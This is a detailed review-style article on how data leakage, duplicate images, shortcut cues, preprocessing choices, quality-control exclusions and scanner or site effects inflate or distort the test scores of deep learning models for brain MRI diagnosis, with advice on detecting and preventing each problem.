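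Young and colleagues report in their review that accuracy in this experiment fell from 94% to 66%. Those figures are correct for one of the three networks on one dataset. On the same data, accuracy fell from 97% to 66% for the second network and from 99% to 69% for the third. Yagis and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks fitted the training data too closely. Better-tuned networks might have been more accurate on new people, which would have narrowed the gap.

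Young and colleagues examined 44 deep learning studies of Alzheimer's disease. The 27 that clearly split their data by person had an average accuracy of 78.5%, while the six with the highest risk of leakage averaged 97.1%. The studies used different tasks and types of data, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Only two of the 44 met all three of the review's criteria: splitting by person, testing on an outside dataset and controlling for confounders such as age and scanner. One of those analysed speech recordings, not brain scans. High-risk methods fell from 66.7% of the reviewed studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period includes only three studies.

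Researchers still split datasets by slice rather than by patient, often because a public collection has no patient identifiers. *Intelligent Alzheimer's diagnosis and disability assessment* (2025) used 33,984 images from such a collection and acknowledges that neighbouring slices may appear in both the training and test sets. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI* (2026) calls its protocol leakage-free because it splits the images before making altered copies for training. This keeps all versions of a slice in the same set, but the study still treats different slices as independent and defends this as established practice.

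Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, tried to measure the overlap in a collection of 6,400 Alzheimer's slices. They found no exact duplicates, but 91.0% of the test slices closely matched a training slice. This figure is hard to interpret because every test slice counted as a match under a slightly looser threshold, and the team didn't try the measure on a collection known to have no overlap. A more basic problem is that repeat runs didn't reproduce the study's 95.9% accuracy. When the team repeated the training with three random seeds, accuracy ranged from 29% to 53%, and they haven't been able to explain the discrepancy.

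### How the tumour collections came to overlap

Many published tumour classifiers rely on a few related collections. The Cheng/Figshare release has 3,064 contrast-enhanced T1 slices from 233 patients with a glioma, meningioma or pituitary tumour. SARTAJ, on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, has 3,264 images and adds a no-tumour class. The Nickparvar collection, also on Kaggle, combines images from both with images of healthy brains from a third collection, Br35H. Its second version, released in February 2026, has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images. The curator stated that this version had no duplicates and no overlap between the training and test sets.

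Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, set out to test how well tumour models transfer between collections, but discovered that most of SARTAJ was inside the Nickparvar collection. They then changed the study into an audit of the data. (They give the collection's size as 7,023 images, which is that of the first version, but the split they tested is the second version's.)

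Their first attempt to find duplicates used a perceptual hash, a short code that summarises the pattern of light and dark in an image. With a common setting, it flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where the team's other checks found no duplicates. Scans of the same body part look too similar for such a coarse method to tell apart. Asare likewise warns that hash matches between brain slices need checking pixel by pixel.

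Vangala and colleagues used a correlation test instead:

1. Shrink each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels.
2. Subtract the image's mean brightness from each pixel, then scale the values so that their squares add up to 1.
3. For each pair of images, multiply the values at matching positions and add up the products.

The correlation is 1 for two copies of the same image, even if one is brighter or has more contrast. The team counted a pair as near-duplicates at 0.98 or above. The threshold has to be high because the typical brain image in the test set had a correlation of 0.92 with its best match in training, and the typical chest X-ray had one of 0.90. The exact threshold mattered little, since raising it to 0.995 only reduced the number of flagged Nickparvar test images from 460 to 432.

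| Images checked | Compared with | Identical files | Near-duplicates, including identical files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar test set (1,600) | Nickparvar training set | 0 | 460 (28.8%) |
| SARTAJ test set (394) | SARTAJ training set | 88 (22.3%) | 259 (65.7%) |
| All of SARTAJ (3,264) | All of Nickparvar | 2,670 (81.8%) | 2,705 (82.9%) |
| Navoneel, another Kaggle collection (253) | All of Nickparvar | 66 (26.1%) | 123 (48.6%) |
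| Chest X-ray test set (624) | Chest X-ray training set | 0 | 0 |

If a developer trains a model on the Nickparvar collection and calls a test on SARTAJ "external validation", about four in five of the test images are also in the Nickparvar collection. Removing the overlap leaves 559 SARTAJ images.

The Kaggle collections don't include patient identifiers, but the Figshare release does. Vangala and colleagues matched Kaggle images to their Figshare originals and copied the identifiers across. They could trace only 201 of the 1,600 Nickparvar test images this way. Of those, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set.

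Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* when they also searched for mirrored and rotated images. They found copies of 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) in the training set. They also traced 917 test images to Figshare, and 915 of these came from patients who also had images in the training set. Only 87 test images had neither a detected copy nor a known patient in training. They used a looser correlation threshold of 0.95, so some of the "copies" may be neighbouring slices, which are also a problem.

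Duplication also occurs beyond small tumour collections. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched 565,000 3D medical images of many body parts from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. Researchers often build new datasets from existing ones, and others then merge these new datasets under different names, so two datasets can share patients even if neither lists the other as a source.

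### A tumour classifier that never sees the brain

To measure how well the source predicts the diagnosis, Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on each image's dimensions, file size, colour mode and JPEG compression settings, but none of its pixels. On the Nickparvar test set, this model separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. On the same task, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two widely used image networks, scored 0.965 and 0.967, and the best of the nine networks tested scored 0.989.

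The baseline works because the no-tumour images come from Br35H, the tumour images come from other sources, and the sources saved their files differently. It is less accurate at identifying the type of tumour. Its balanced accuracy across all four classes was 0.652, where chance is 0.25.

The image networks received only pixels, resized to a standard grid, so they had no direct access to these file properties. But resizing, compression and framing leave traces in the pixels that a network could learn to recognise. The baseline therefore makes a score of 0.96 on this test weak evidence that a network can detect tumours, although it doesn't prove that the networks used these traces.

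In the chest X-ray training set, file properties separated the two classes with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, but on the official test set they did no better than chance (0.496). A model that relied on these properties would have failed that test but passed the Nickparvar one.

### Why did the scores barely move?

Vangala and colleagues expected scores to fall once they removed the 460 near-duplicates from the Nickparvar test set. They trained nine types of network, three times each, to sort images into the four classes. They then scored each network on all 1,600 test images and on the remaining 1,140.

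Average balanced accuracy rose by 0.009. The best network, ConvNeXt-T, stayed at 0.950, while the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622. Vangala and colleagues suggest three possible explanations:

- The duplicated images may be no easier than the others, and perhaps harder, since removing them helped the weakest networks most.
- The networks may not have memorised individual images, because training was short and randomly altered each image every time it appeared.
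- The task may already be so easy, thanks to the source clues and patient overlap, that memorising images adds nothing.

To test whether the duplicated images were easier, the team used two general models that they hadn't trained on these collections. One scored 0.035 higher on the duplicated images and the other 0.101 lower, so the test was inconclusive. The team also estimated how much each prediction relied on areas outside the brain, expecting a network to rely less on anatomy for an image it had memorised. The share from outside the brain was almost the same for duplicated images (29.1%) and the rest (28.1%), which the team takes as evidence against memorisation.

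Duong and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for the similar scores. They found copies of 1,269 test images in the training set, but Vangala and colleagues had removed only 460. At least 809 of the 1,140 supposedly clean images therefore still had a mirrored, rotated or slightly less similar copy in training. Both test sets in the experiment were heavily contaminated, so similar scores are not surprising. This also weakens the evidence from areas outside the brain, because both groups of test images included some with copies in training.

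On the 559 SARTAJ images that remained after cleaning, average balanced accuracy was only 0.030 lower than on the Nickparvar test set. This small drop is not strong evidence of generalization to new patients, because those images may be other slices from the same patients, and SARTAJ has known errors in its glioma labels.

### How much does patient overlap add?

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, examined the original Figshare release, where every slice has a patient identifier. They found no exact duplicates among the 3,064 slices and little sign of near-duplicates between patients, so they could study patient overlap without duplicates affecting the result.

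They divided the slices into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every slice. They did this once with each patient's slices kept together and once with the slices assigned at random. Both versions had the same number of slices of each tumour type in each part. With random assignment, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one part.

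| Model | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by slice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 |

A gain of 3 to 5 percentage points hides more than half of each model's errors. For example, ResNet50's average error rate across tumour types fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.032 to 0.003, so its probabilities looked far more trustworthy than they would be for new patients. The gain stayed between 3 and 5 points when Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with new random splits and training runs.

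Duong and colleagues found a similar effect in the Nickparvar collection. In an earlier analysis, they kept detected duplicates on the same side of the split. When they also kept each known patient's images together and improved their search for copies, accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 points.

Vangala and colleagues' stable scores don't contradict these results, because the two studies measured different effects. Vangala and colleagues removed some of the test images without retraining their networks, which shows whether those images had raised the score. Li and Oluwadare retrained their models and tested them on the same images under both splits, which shows how much the score rises when a model can train on other slices from the test patients.

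Neither study shows exactly what the models learned. Vangala and colleagues never retrained their networks with different patients in the training and test sets, and they can't tell how far the networks recognised tumours rather than the source of the images. In Li and Oluwadare's study, two slices from one patient share a brain, a tumour and a scanner, any of which could help a model. The Figshare release doesn't record which scanner or hospital each slice came from.

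Li and Oluwadare tested the effect of patient overlap by keeping the test slices fixed and changing only the training data. Some models were trained on other slices from the test patients, while others were trained on the same number of slices, showing the same tumour types, from different patients. In one part of the data, including the test patients in training raised balanced accuracy by 0.059 for ResNet50 and 0.045 for DenseNet121. In another part, the gains were 0.002 and 0.019. Only the 0.059 gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and adding slices from more of the test patients didn't consistently increase the gain.

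They also hid parts of the images. With the tumour hidden, balanced accuracy was still about 0.80 to 0.93. With only the tumour visible, it was 0.36 to 0.48, not far above the chance level of 0.33. The models clearly used the area around the tumour, but the blanked-out area may have revealed the tumour's position, and the masked images looked very different from those in training.

### Choosing features too early, and relatives in the data

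Data from test patients can influence a model even if none of their scans are in the training set. This happens when researchers use the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model receives.

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) tested this mistake on connectomes, which are maps of the connections between brain regions. The functional MRI data covered 268 regions, giving 35,778 possible connections, and the models used the 5% most closely related to the outcome. With so many connections, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. If researchers choose connections using everyone's data, they favour those that also happen to correlate with the outcome in the test participants.

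In a dataset of several hundred young people, the team measured the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows how this correlation was affected when the team chose connections before splitting the data and, separately, when they duplicated 20% of the participants.

| Outcome | Correct method | Connections chosen before the split | 20% of people duplicated |
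|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Leakage made little difference for age, which the model could already predict well, but it made a model that could not predict attention problems look useful. The same pattern may help explain why splitting by slice added about 30 points in the Alzheimer's experiments but only 3 to 5 for tumour type, which had much less room for improvement. The studies used different models and data, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

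Choosing features too early has affected published work. Rosenblatt and colleagues give the example of a widely cited article, now retracted, on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Once other researchers removed this error, the model had no predictive power.

Relatives are a milder problem. Their brains tend to be more alike than those of strangers, so a model might learn something about a test participant from a brother or sister in the training set. In the full datasets, putting relatives in both the training and test sets raised the correlation by at most 0.02, but most participants had no relatives in the data. In a sample of 563 twin pairs, the increase was 0.02 to 0.04.

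Leakage can also lower a score. When Rosenblatt and colleagues adjusted for variables such as age and sex using the whole dataset instead of only the training data, predictions generally got worse. Correcting for differences between scanning sites using the whole dataset had almost no effect in their study, but they expect a large effect when patients and healthy people come from different sites.

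### How to prevent each kind of overlap

| Problem | How to detect it | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate images | Correlate test images with training images, including mirrored and rotated versions | Keep all copies on the same side of the split, or delete the extras |
| Several slices or visits from one patient | Look for patient identifiers that appear on both sides | Split by patient before doing anything else |
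| Source predicts the diagnosis | Train a baseline on file properties | Use sources that each supply every diagnosis |
| Features chosen using the test data | Check the order of steps in the code | Choose features again within each training set |
| Relatives on both sides | Check family identifiers | Keep each family together |

When patients have several scans, the simplest approach is to keep only one. *MEMOIR-VLM* (2026) describes a study that kept the latest scan from each of 2,363 ADNI participants, split the data by person and then confirmed that no identifier appeared in both sets. Keeping one scan discards information about change over time, so a study of progression should keep all of a person's scans in the same set.

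When a collection contains both duplicate images and multiple images from the same patient, developers have to account for both when they group images. If image A is a copy of image B, and image B comes from the same patient as image C, all three belong in the same set, either training or test. Duong and colleagues applied this rule to the Nickparvar collection and got 754 groups, the largest containing 84 images. Some slices from one patient may still be split between the training and test sets, because the images of healthy brains and some of the tumour images have no patient identifiers.

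If nobody can recover the patient identifiers, developers can still train a model on the collection, but they should test it on patients from elsewhere. A test score from data split by slice is at best an upper limit on how well the model would do with new patients.

Source clues are the hardest to remove because the Nickparvar collection has no healthy brains from the sources that provided its tumours, and splitting it differently cannot change that. Converting every file to the same size and format would stop the file-header baseline from working, but traces of the original processing could remain in the pixels. A sound test needs people with and without tumours from the same hospitals, scanned and processed in the same way. The file-header baseline is still worth running first, since Vangala and colleagues' version takes under a minute on an ordinary computer.

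People who assemble collections can prevent much of this by recording where each image came from. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short standard record of a collection's sources, known overlaps and removed duplicates. They also published hashes of the images they searched, so others can check new datasets against them. They recommend using both the record and the hashes, because hashes can't detect every duplicate.

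## Does preprocessing make a test fairer or introduce new errors?

Scans from different hospitals differ in orientation, resolution and brightness, and a model can fail a test because of those differences alone. Preprocessing reduces them, but each step also alters the image. If a step alters patients' scans differently from healthy people's, it can give the model a new clue to the diagnosis. *Accuracy of Deep Learning in Detecting Cerebral Microbleeds*, a review of models that find tiny bleeds in the brain, raises this concern about study design. All 42 studies it reviewed compared cases with separate controls, so the two groups' scans may have come from different scanners or been preprocessed differently.

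### What shared preprocessing saves

If two teams download the same raw scans and prepare them differently, a gap between their scores could come from the preparation instead of the models. A shared processed release removes that doubt and spares each team the work. In a test by Yasinzai and colleagues, their BrainScape software downloaded and processed 120 scans on one workstation in about 33 minutes. At that rate, the whole collection of 46,583 scans would take about nine days.

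Checking the scans takes more human effort. The BrainScape team inspected them by eye and removed 1,516 people from 81 of its 160 datasets because their scans had faults such as motion, missing pixels or face removal that had cut into the brain.

Shared preprocessing also makes a test easier to repeat, provided everyone runs the same software. BrainScape stores the settings for each dataset in a file that others can reuse. Its default pipeline uses version 0.4.0 of a specific package to align a patient's sequences with one another, move them onto a standard atlas, strip the skull and scale the brightness. Its alternative pipeline, sMRIPrep, runs the latest stable version, so two people who use the same settings file a year apart could get different images.

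### How each step can fail

Many preprocessing tools work best on a brain of roughly normal shape, which the patients in a medical test often don't have.

| Step | What it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-field correction | Gradual brightness changes from an uneven magnetic field | Can mistake a large tumour or widespread swelling for uneven brightness and fade it |
| Registration | Differences in position and, in some versions, size and shape | Finds nothing in a healthy template that matches a tumour; can squeeze enlarged ventricles towards normal size |
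| Skull-stripping | Scalp, skull, eyes and neck | Can cut off a tumour at the brain's edge or leave membranes and fluid around a shrunken brain |
| Resampling, which recalculates the scan on a new voxel grid | Differences in voxel size | Can blur a small lesion; can't restore detail lost between thick slices |
| Intensity scaling | Differences in brightness units | A large, bright lesion shifts the scale for the whole brain |

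An example with invented numbers shows the last failure. Healthy tissue in a scan has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so a voxel of 120 gets a scaled value of (120 − 100) / 20 = 1. If a tumour with a mean brightness of 200 and the same standard deviation fills a tenth of the brain, the overall mean rises to 110 and the overall standard deviation to about 36. The model then receives a value of (120 − 110) / 36 ≈ 0.28 for the same healthy voxel, although the tissue there hasn't changed.

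None of these steps corrects the effects of motion. If a patient moves during a scan, the border between grey and white matter blurs in the image, which can make the cortex look thinner than it is. In a dementia test, this apparent thinning resembles shrinkage.

Running a preprocessing step twice can also introduce errors. Five of BrainScape's datasets came already skull-stripped, but some of them included incompletely stripped scans. When Yasinzai and colleagues ran the stripping program on these mixed datasets, it also removed brain tissue. They excluded the incompletely stripped scans, from about 130 people, to keep one default pipeline for the collection.

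Automatic quality scores for the whole brain can stay high even when software fails around a tumour, the area that matters most, because the tumour occupies only a small part of the head. *Deep learning-based brain segmentation model performance validation with clinical radiotherapy CT* (2024) compared scores for software that divides the brain into regions, using CT and MRI scans of 260 patients. In one patient, the software failed around the tumour and the treated tissue on both types of scan, yet the MRI result scored 0.813, not far below the 0.851 of a patient in whom the software captured nearly all the normal-looking brain.

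### Can a model diagnose Alzheimer's from a silhouette?

Tinauer and colleagues (2025) tested how much an Alzheimer's model depends on skull-stripping. They used 990 ADNI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of matched controls, and split the data by patient. They trained a network on eight versions of the scans. Some versions included the skull and others didn't, and some were reduced to pure black and white at different brightness thresholds.

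Accuracy was about 71% on whole-head scans and about 82% after skull-stripping. It was still about 82% when the team reduced the stripped scans to black and white at the highest threshold, which removes nearly all the texture of the brain tissue.

Tinauer and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning. They argue that the network relies on the sharp edge that skull-stripping software creates between the brain and the black background, instead of on the tissue. If they are right, a developer would be wrong to conclude from the 82% that the model has found subtle changes in grey matter.

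The results support the claim about texture well, since a network that does equally well without texture doesn't need it. They are weaker evidence that the remaining clue is false, because Alzheimer's disease changes the brain's shape. Fluid is dark on a T1 scan, so a threshold that turns fluid black and tissue white can preserve enlarged ventricles and widened grooves between the folds. Both are real signs of shrinkage that radiologists also look for.

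The rise from 71% to 82% could also be a real improvement. A whole-head scan includes the jaw, scalp and neck, which vary between people for reasons unrelated to dementia. A network with fewer than 2,000 scans to learn from may do better without them.

The brain's outline in a stripped scan probably reflects both anatomy and software error. A stripping program might leave more fluid around a shrunken brain, and that error would correlate with the disease. A model could use the error as a clue as long as everyone used the same program, but the clue might fail with another. A tester could check this by stripping the test scans with a second program and running the finished model again. If accuracy fell sharply, the model probably depended on how the first program draws the edge. The tester could also cut every scan with the same generous mask, which makes the edge identical for everyone but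 keeps the anatomy inside it.

*The effect of skull-stripping on transfer learning for 3D MRI models* (Druzhinina and Kondrateva, 2022) suggested that skull-stripping can change how robust and reproducible the patterns learned from ADNI are. Registration could also introduce errors, because software might align shrunken brains less well. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) checked for this by dividing the brain into 69 regions and counting how many contained tissue after alignment. The median count was 69 in every group, from healthy people to those with Alzheimer's disease. Gross failures are therefore unlikely to explain its results, but a region can contain tissue and still be a few millimetres out of place.

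### When brain shape reveals the source

Using brain shape to classify scans is harder to justify when the disease doesn't affect that shape. Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) found in *An unexpected confounder* that networks classifying scans from different databases use brain shape even when it has no clinical relevance. Shape can therefore reveal a scan's source, much as file properties did in the tumour collections. Skull-stripping, which developers often use to remove irrelevant information, doesn't prevent this.

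The usual alignment is affine, meaning it shifts, rotates and stretches the whole brain at once and leaves much of its individual shape intact. Dauchelle and colleagues added deformable registration, which bends the image locally so that everyone's brain contours line up. This removed the effect of brain shape in their experiments.

Deformable registration suits some diseases better than others. For a disease with small lesions deep in the brain, the outer contour is mostly a distraction. For Alzheimer's disease, warping every brain image to the same contour could erase some of the shrinkage that the model should detect. If an Alzheimer's model became less accurate after registration, that alone would not show that it had been using a shortcut.

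### Images that were processed before the test began

Processing done before a dataset is released can also make a model look better than it is, and the dataset's users may not know about it. The best-known demonstration concerns models that reconstruct images from fast MRI scans. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) took raw scanner data, processed them in ways common in public databases and measured how much better three reconstruction methods then appeared to perform.

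An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, a set of measurements called k-space, which a computer converts into an image. The centre of k-space holds the broad shapes and the edges hold the fine detail. Skipping some measurements makes a scan faster, and reconstruction models estimate the missing ones. Developers need raw k-space to test these models properly, but few databases provide it, so many developers run the conversion backwards on finished images instead.

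Commercial scanners often enlarge an image by adding zeros around the edge of k-space. Later processing turns those zeros into other values, so when a developer converts the image back to k-space, the artificial part looks like real data. The real measurements are in the centre, which most fast-scanning schemes sample most densely. In one of Shimron and colleagues' examples, a test that nominally kept 17% of the data (a sixfold speed-up) kept 38% of the real data (a 2.6-fold speed-up), making the model's task much easier than the paper would report.

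JPEG compression makes models appear more accurate than they are. It discards detail that is hard to reproduce, and the tester then compares the model's output with a reference image that lacks that detail, so the measured error falls even though the images look worse.

| Deep learning method | Error on unprocessed data | Error on processed data | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros added to double the k-space size | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | 41% |
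| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.0111 | 0.0071 | 36% |

The study's two older methods, which don't use deep learning, benefited too. When the team trained a network on data with added zeros and tested it on data without them, its performance dropped by up to 47%. These measurements come from knee scans, with a test set of 122 slices from seven people, so the percentages may not apply to brain scans, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the body part. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir have since worked on mathematical limits for the error in a related case, where an algorithm has filled in missing k-space before the developer receives the data (*Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, 2025).

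Shimron and colleagues partly accept the common defence that processed data can still show which of several methods is best, but they point out that researchers compare speed-up factors across papers. A careful team that tests on raw data will report a lower factor and look less competitive.

Testing a tumour or dementia model on finished images is much less of a problem, because such a model will receive finished images in a hospital. The same archive can therefore be suitable for testing a tumour detector but not for testing a faster scanning method.

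### Wrong headers and hidden failures

Some errors start in the file header. Diffusion MRI depends on it heavily, because software needs to know the direction and strength of each magnetic pulse. The signal follows

S = S₀e^(−bD)

where S₀ is the signal without diffusion weighting, b the strength of the weighting and D how freely water moves. Suppose a scan with b = 1,000 s/mm² halves the signal. Then D is ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.0007 mm²/s. If the header wrongly gives b as 2,000, the software calculates half that value, and the tissue appears to restrict water twice as much as it does. Nothing in the picture itself would look wrong.

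Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control*, inspected the outputs of seven pipelines on 18,328 diffusion scans from nine datasets, including ADNI. The most common header error they found was a left-right flip in the recorded pulse directions. A flip is visible in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, where the calculated fibre directions should form a U. Header errors like this often affect a whole dataset, so Kim and colleagues recommend processing and checking a few scans first.

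Kim and colleagues also found outputs that looked fine but depended on an earlier step that had failed. One of the pipelines estimates the age of a person's white matter as a single number, and a reviewer can't tell from a result of 74 that the underlying scan was misaligned. All the raw scans had passed a visual check beforehand, so checking only the raw data would have missed these failures. Only one trained rater reviewed each output, so the study doesn't show how often two raters would agree.

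A statistical filter for extreme values can't fully replace visual inspection. *Quality assurance of the Federal Interagency Traumatic Brain Injury Research (FITBIR) database* (2025) rejected measurements more than five standard deviations from a study's mean and traced many of them to errors in skull-stripping and segmentation. Similar errors that shifted a measurement less would remain in the data.

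### Who is missing after quality control?

Removing bad scans makes a dataset cleaner, but patients produce more bad scans than healthy people do. In *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites*, Pinheiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing them from a public collection of functional MRI scans from 579 autistic people and 698 others. They applied two common limits, one on average head movement and one on the share of images with too much movement.

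| | Autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| People before quality control | 579 | 698 |
| Excluded by either limit | 179 (30.9%) | 129 (18.5%) |
| People left | 400 | 569 |

After exclusions, the autistic share of the sample falls from 45% to 41%. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that the people who remain may be less severely affected, but in their data the excluded autistic participants had a slightly higher average IQ than those who stayed, 108 against 104. IQ doesn't measure how hard someone finds it to lie still in a noisy scanner, so the remaining group could still be unrepresentative in other ways. The study didn't examine structural scans.

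The pattern also appears outside autism studies. *Head motion in the UK Biobank imaging subsample* found, in about 50,000 people, that those in poorer health generally moved more and were less likely to have complete, usable data. Even among people with usable scans, those in poorer health moved more, so excluding unusable scans had not removed the problem.

Exclusion rates can also be similar across groups. *Homology-based Morphometry of Brain Atrophy* (2026) rejected 396 of 1,161 ADNI scans from 3 T machines because the software had divided the tissue wrongly. The rates were 35.2% for healthy people, 32.6% for people with MCI and 37.3% for those with Alzheimer's disease. The study concludes that its checks introduced no diagnostic bias. The similar rates support that conclusion for the balance of groups, but they don't rule out that the rejected Alzheimer's patients had more shrinkage than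 the accepted ones.

Some rules exclude people because of their disease or earlier procedures. *White matter hyperintensity shape is related to long-term progression of cerebrovascular disease*, a study of older people in Reykjavik, removed 460 of 4,614 participants because they had infarcts (areas of dead tissue) larger than 1.5 cm, and another 124 because the software had marked too much tissue as damaged. These exclusions may suit a study of lesion shape, but a model tested on the remaining people hasn't been tested on the one in ten with large infarcts. *The University of Texas Southwestern Glioma Dataset* leaves out anyone who had already had surgery or a biopsy, so it can't be used to test a model on patients returning after an operation.

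A quality check can flag a scan because the brain is unusual, even if disease isn't one of its criteria. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) flagged scans for review if the Dice overlap between the brain mask and a standard template was below 0.95. A brain 10% smaller than the template by volume, lying entirely inside it, has an overlap of 2 × 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 0.947. A good scan of that brain would be flagged unless registration had stretched it to fit the template.

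Excluding scans that fail quality control can raise or lower a model's score. Severe dementia is often easier to detect than mild dementia, so losing the sickest patients can lower sensitivity. Blurred scans are harder to classify, so losing those can raise it. In an invented test on 100 patients with dementia, 30 scans fail quality control and the model detects dementia in 63 of the other 70, or 90%. If it would detect dementia in only 15 of the 30 bad scans, its sensitivity across all the patients is 78%. If the product refuses to process bad scans, it detects 63 of the 100 cases and sends 30 patients back for another scan or a human reading. A hospital needs all of these figures, so reporting only the 90% is not enough.

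*Using Propensity Score Matching to Control for MRI Scan Quality* proposes keeping more of the poorer scans and comparing patients with controls whose scans are of similar quality. This comparison can show whether a model is recognising movement instead of disease. It doesn't replace a test on everyone who was scanned, because matching changes who is in the sample.

### Repeating the test with a second pipeline

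Dataset curators can prevent many of these problems by releasing both the processed version of each scan and the earliest version that privacy rules allow. The processed files should come with the exact version of every program used, its settings, and a list of excluded scans with the reasons. BrainScape records its exclusions so that others can reverse them. Shimron and colleagues also ask curators to describe the processing in full, since users can't correct for an undisclosed step.

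A tester who has the raw scans can run a second pipeline. The choice of software can affect the results even with standard settings. *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features* (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier study using two common packages. The researchers saw no significant faults in how one package divided the brain tissue, but brain-masking errors in the other affected the result.

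The repeat test measures different things depending on whether the tester retrains the model. Running the finished model on newly processed scans measures how much it depends on the original software. If performance drops, that might only mean that a hospital has to install the same pipeline. Retraining the model on scans from the second pipeline shows whether a research finding, such as one model beating another, still holds. If model A leads by three points under one pipeline and trails by three under the other, the test hasn't established which model is better.

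The comparison should use the same patients under both pipelines. Each pipeline will fail on some scans, often different ones, so the tester should also report how many scans each could not process and those patients' diagnoses. For a product that does its own preprocessing, the test has to start from the files the hospital's scanner produces, because the hospital would have to deal with any failure along the way.

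## Does a model learn the disease or the scanner?

Suppose two hospitals each supply brain scans from 100 people to an open dataset. At hospital A, 80 of the 100 people have the disease, and at hospital B only 20 do. If the two scanners produce slightly different images, a model can label everyone from A ill and everyone from B healthy and be correct for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Splitting the data by patient won't expose the problem, because the training and test sets both include people from both hospitals. At a third hospital, where half the people scanned have the disease, the model can only label people according to which of the two scanners the new one resembles. If the images look like hospital A's, the model labels everyone ill and is correct half the time, no better than chance.

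Training can produce such a model even when the scans show a real sign of the disease. Suppose 70% of patients have the sign and 70% of healthy people don't. At hospital A, the overall odds of disease are 4 to 1. If the sign is absent, they fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so "ill" is still the better guess. At hospital B, "healthy" is the better guess even when the sign is present. The most accurate model for this dataset therefore predicts from the hospital alone. A model that used only the sign would be less accurate here, at 70%, but would keep about the same accuracy at the third hospital.

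A site effect is a systematic difference between scans caused by where and how they were made. A model can use it as a shortcut when the site also predicts the diagnosis, and adding more sites doesn't necessarily prevent this. With 20 hospitals, ten like A and ten like B, guessing the diagnosis from the hospital is still 80% accurate. Guessing this way stops working only if patients make up the same proportion of every hospital's scans. The tumour collection whose file properties nearly revealed the diagnosis is an extreme case, because all its scans of healthy brains came from one source.

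An easy check is to score the model separately at each hospital. In the example, the model makes the same prediction for everyone at a given hospital, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 at each, although it is 0.8 for the two hospitals combined.

### Field strength as a clue in ADNI

A single, carefully run study can have the same problem if it uses more than one kind of scanner. Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2022) showed in *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* that ignoring field strength can bias the results of deep learning models that use ADNI scans to predict who will develop Alzheimer's dementia.

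Counts from another study indicate how large the bias could be. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) selected 514 ADNI participants with MCI. Of the 254 who developed Alzheimer's disease within five years, 72% had their scan at 1.5 T, compared with 47% of the 260 who stayed stable. Predicting decline for everyone scanned at 1.5 T and stability for everyone scanned at 3 T would therefore give a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 53% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. Wen and colleagues' whole-brain network scored 0.73 on a similar task with other ADNI participants. The link between field strength and decline probably arose because ADNI relied on 1.5 T scanners in its first phase and moved to 3 T later, so field strength partly reflects when a person joined.

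*Effects of hardware heterogeneity on the performance of SVM Alzheimer's disease classifier* (Abdulkadir, Mortamet and colleagues, 2011) found that hardware made little difference in ADNI. The team trained a simple classifier to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using scans of 417 participants from 56 sites. With 95 people per group, average accuracy on new people was 84.5% when every scan came from a 1.5 T machine and 84.2% when the team mixed in 3 T scans. Classifiers trained on a single type of hardware did no better than those trained on the same number of mixed scans.

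The team also had scans of about 100 people at both field strengths, so it could measure how much the scanner changed one person's result. The average scores of patients and healthy people were 1.02 apart on the classifier's scale. The change in a person's score had a standard deviation of 0.08 between repeat scans on the same machine and 0.20 between scans at different field strengths. The changes went equally in both directions. Abdulkadir and colleagues estimate that the choice of scanner would alter the classifier's decision in about 5% of cases.

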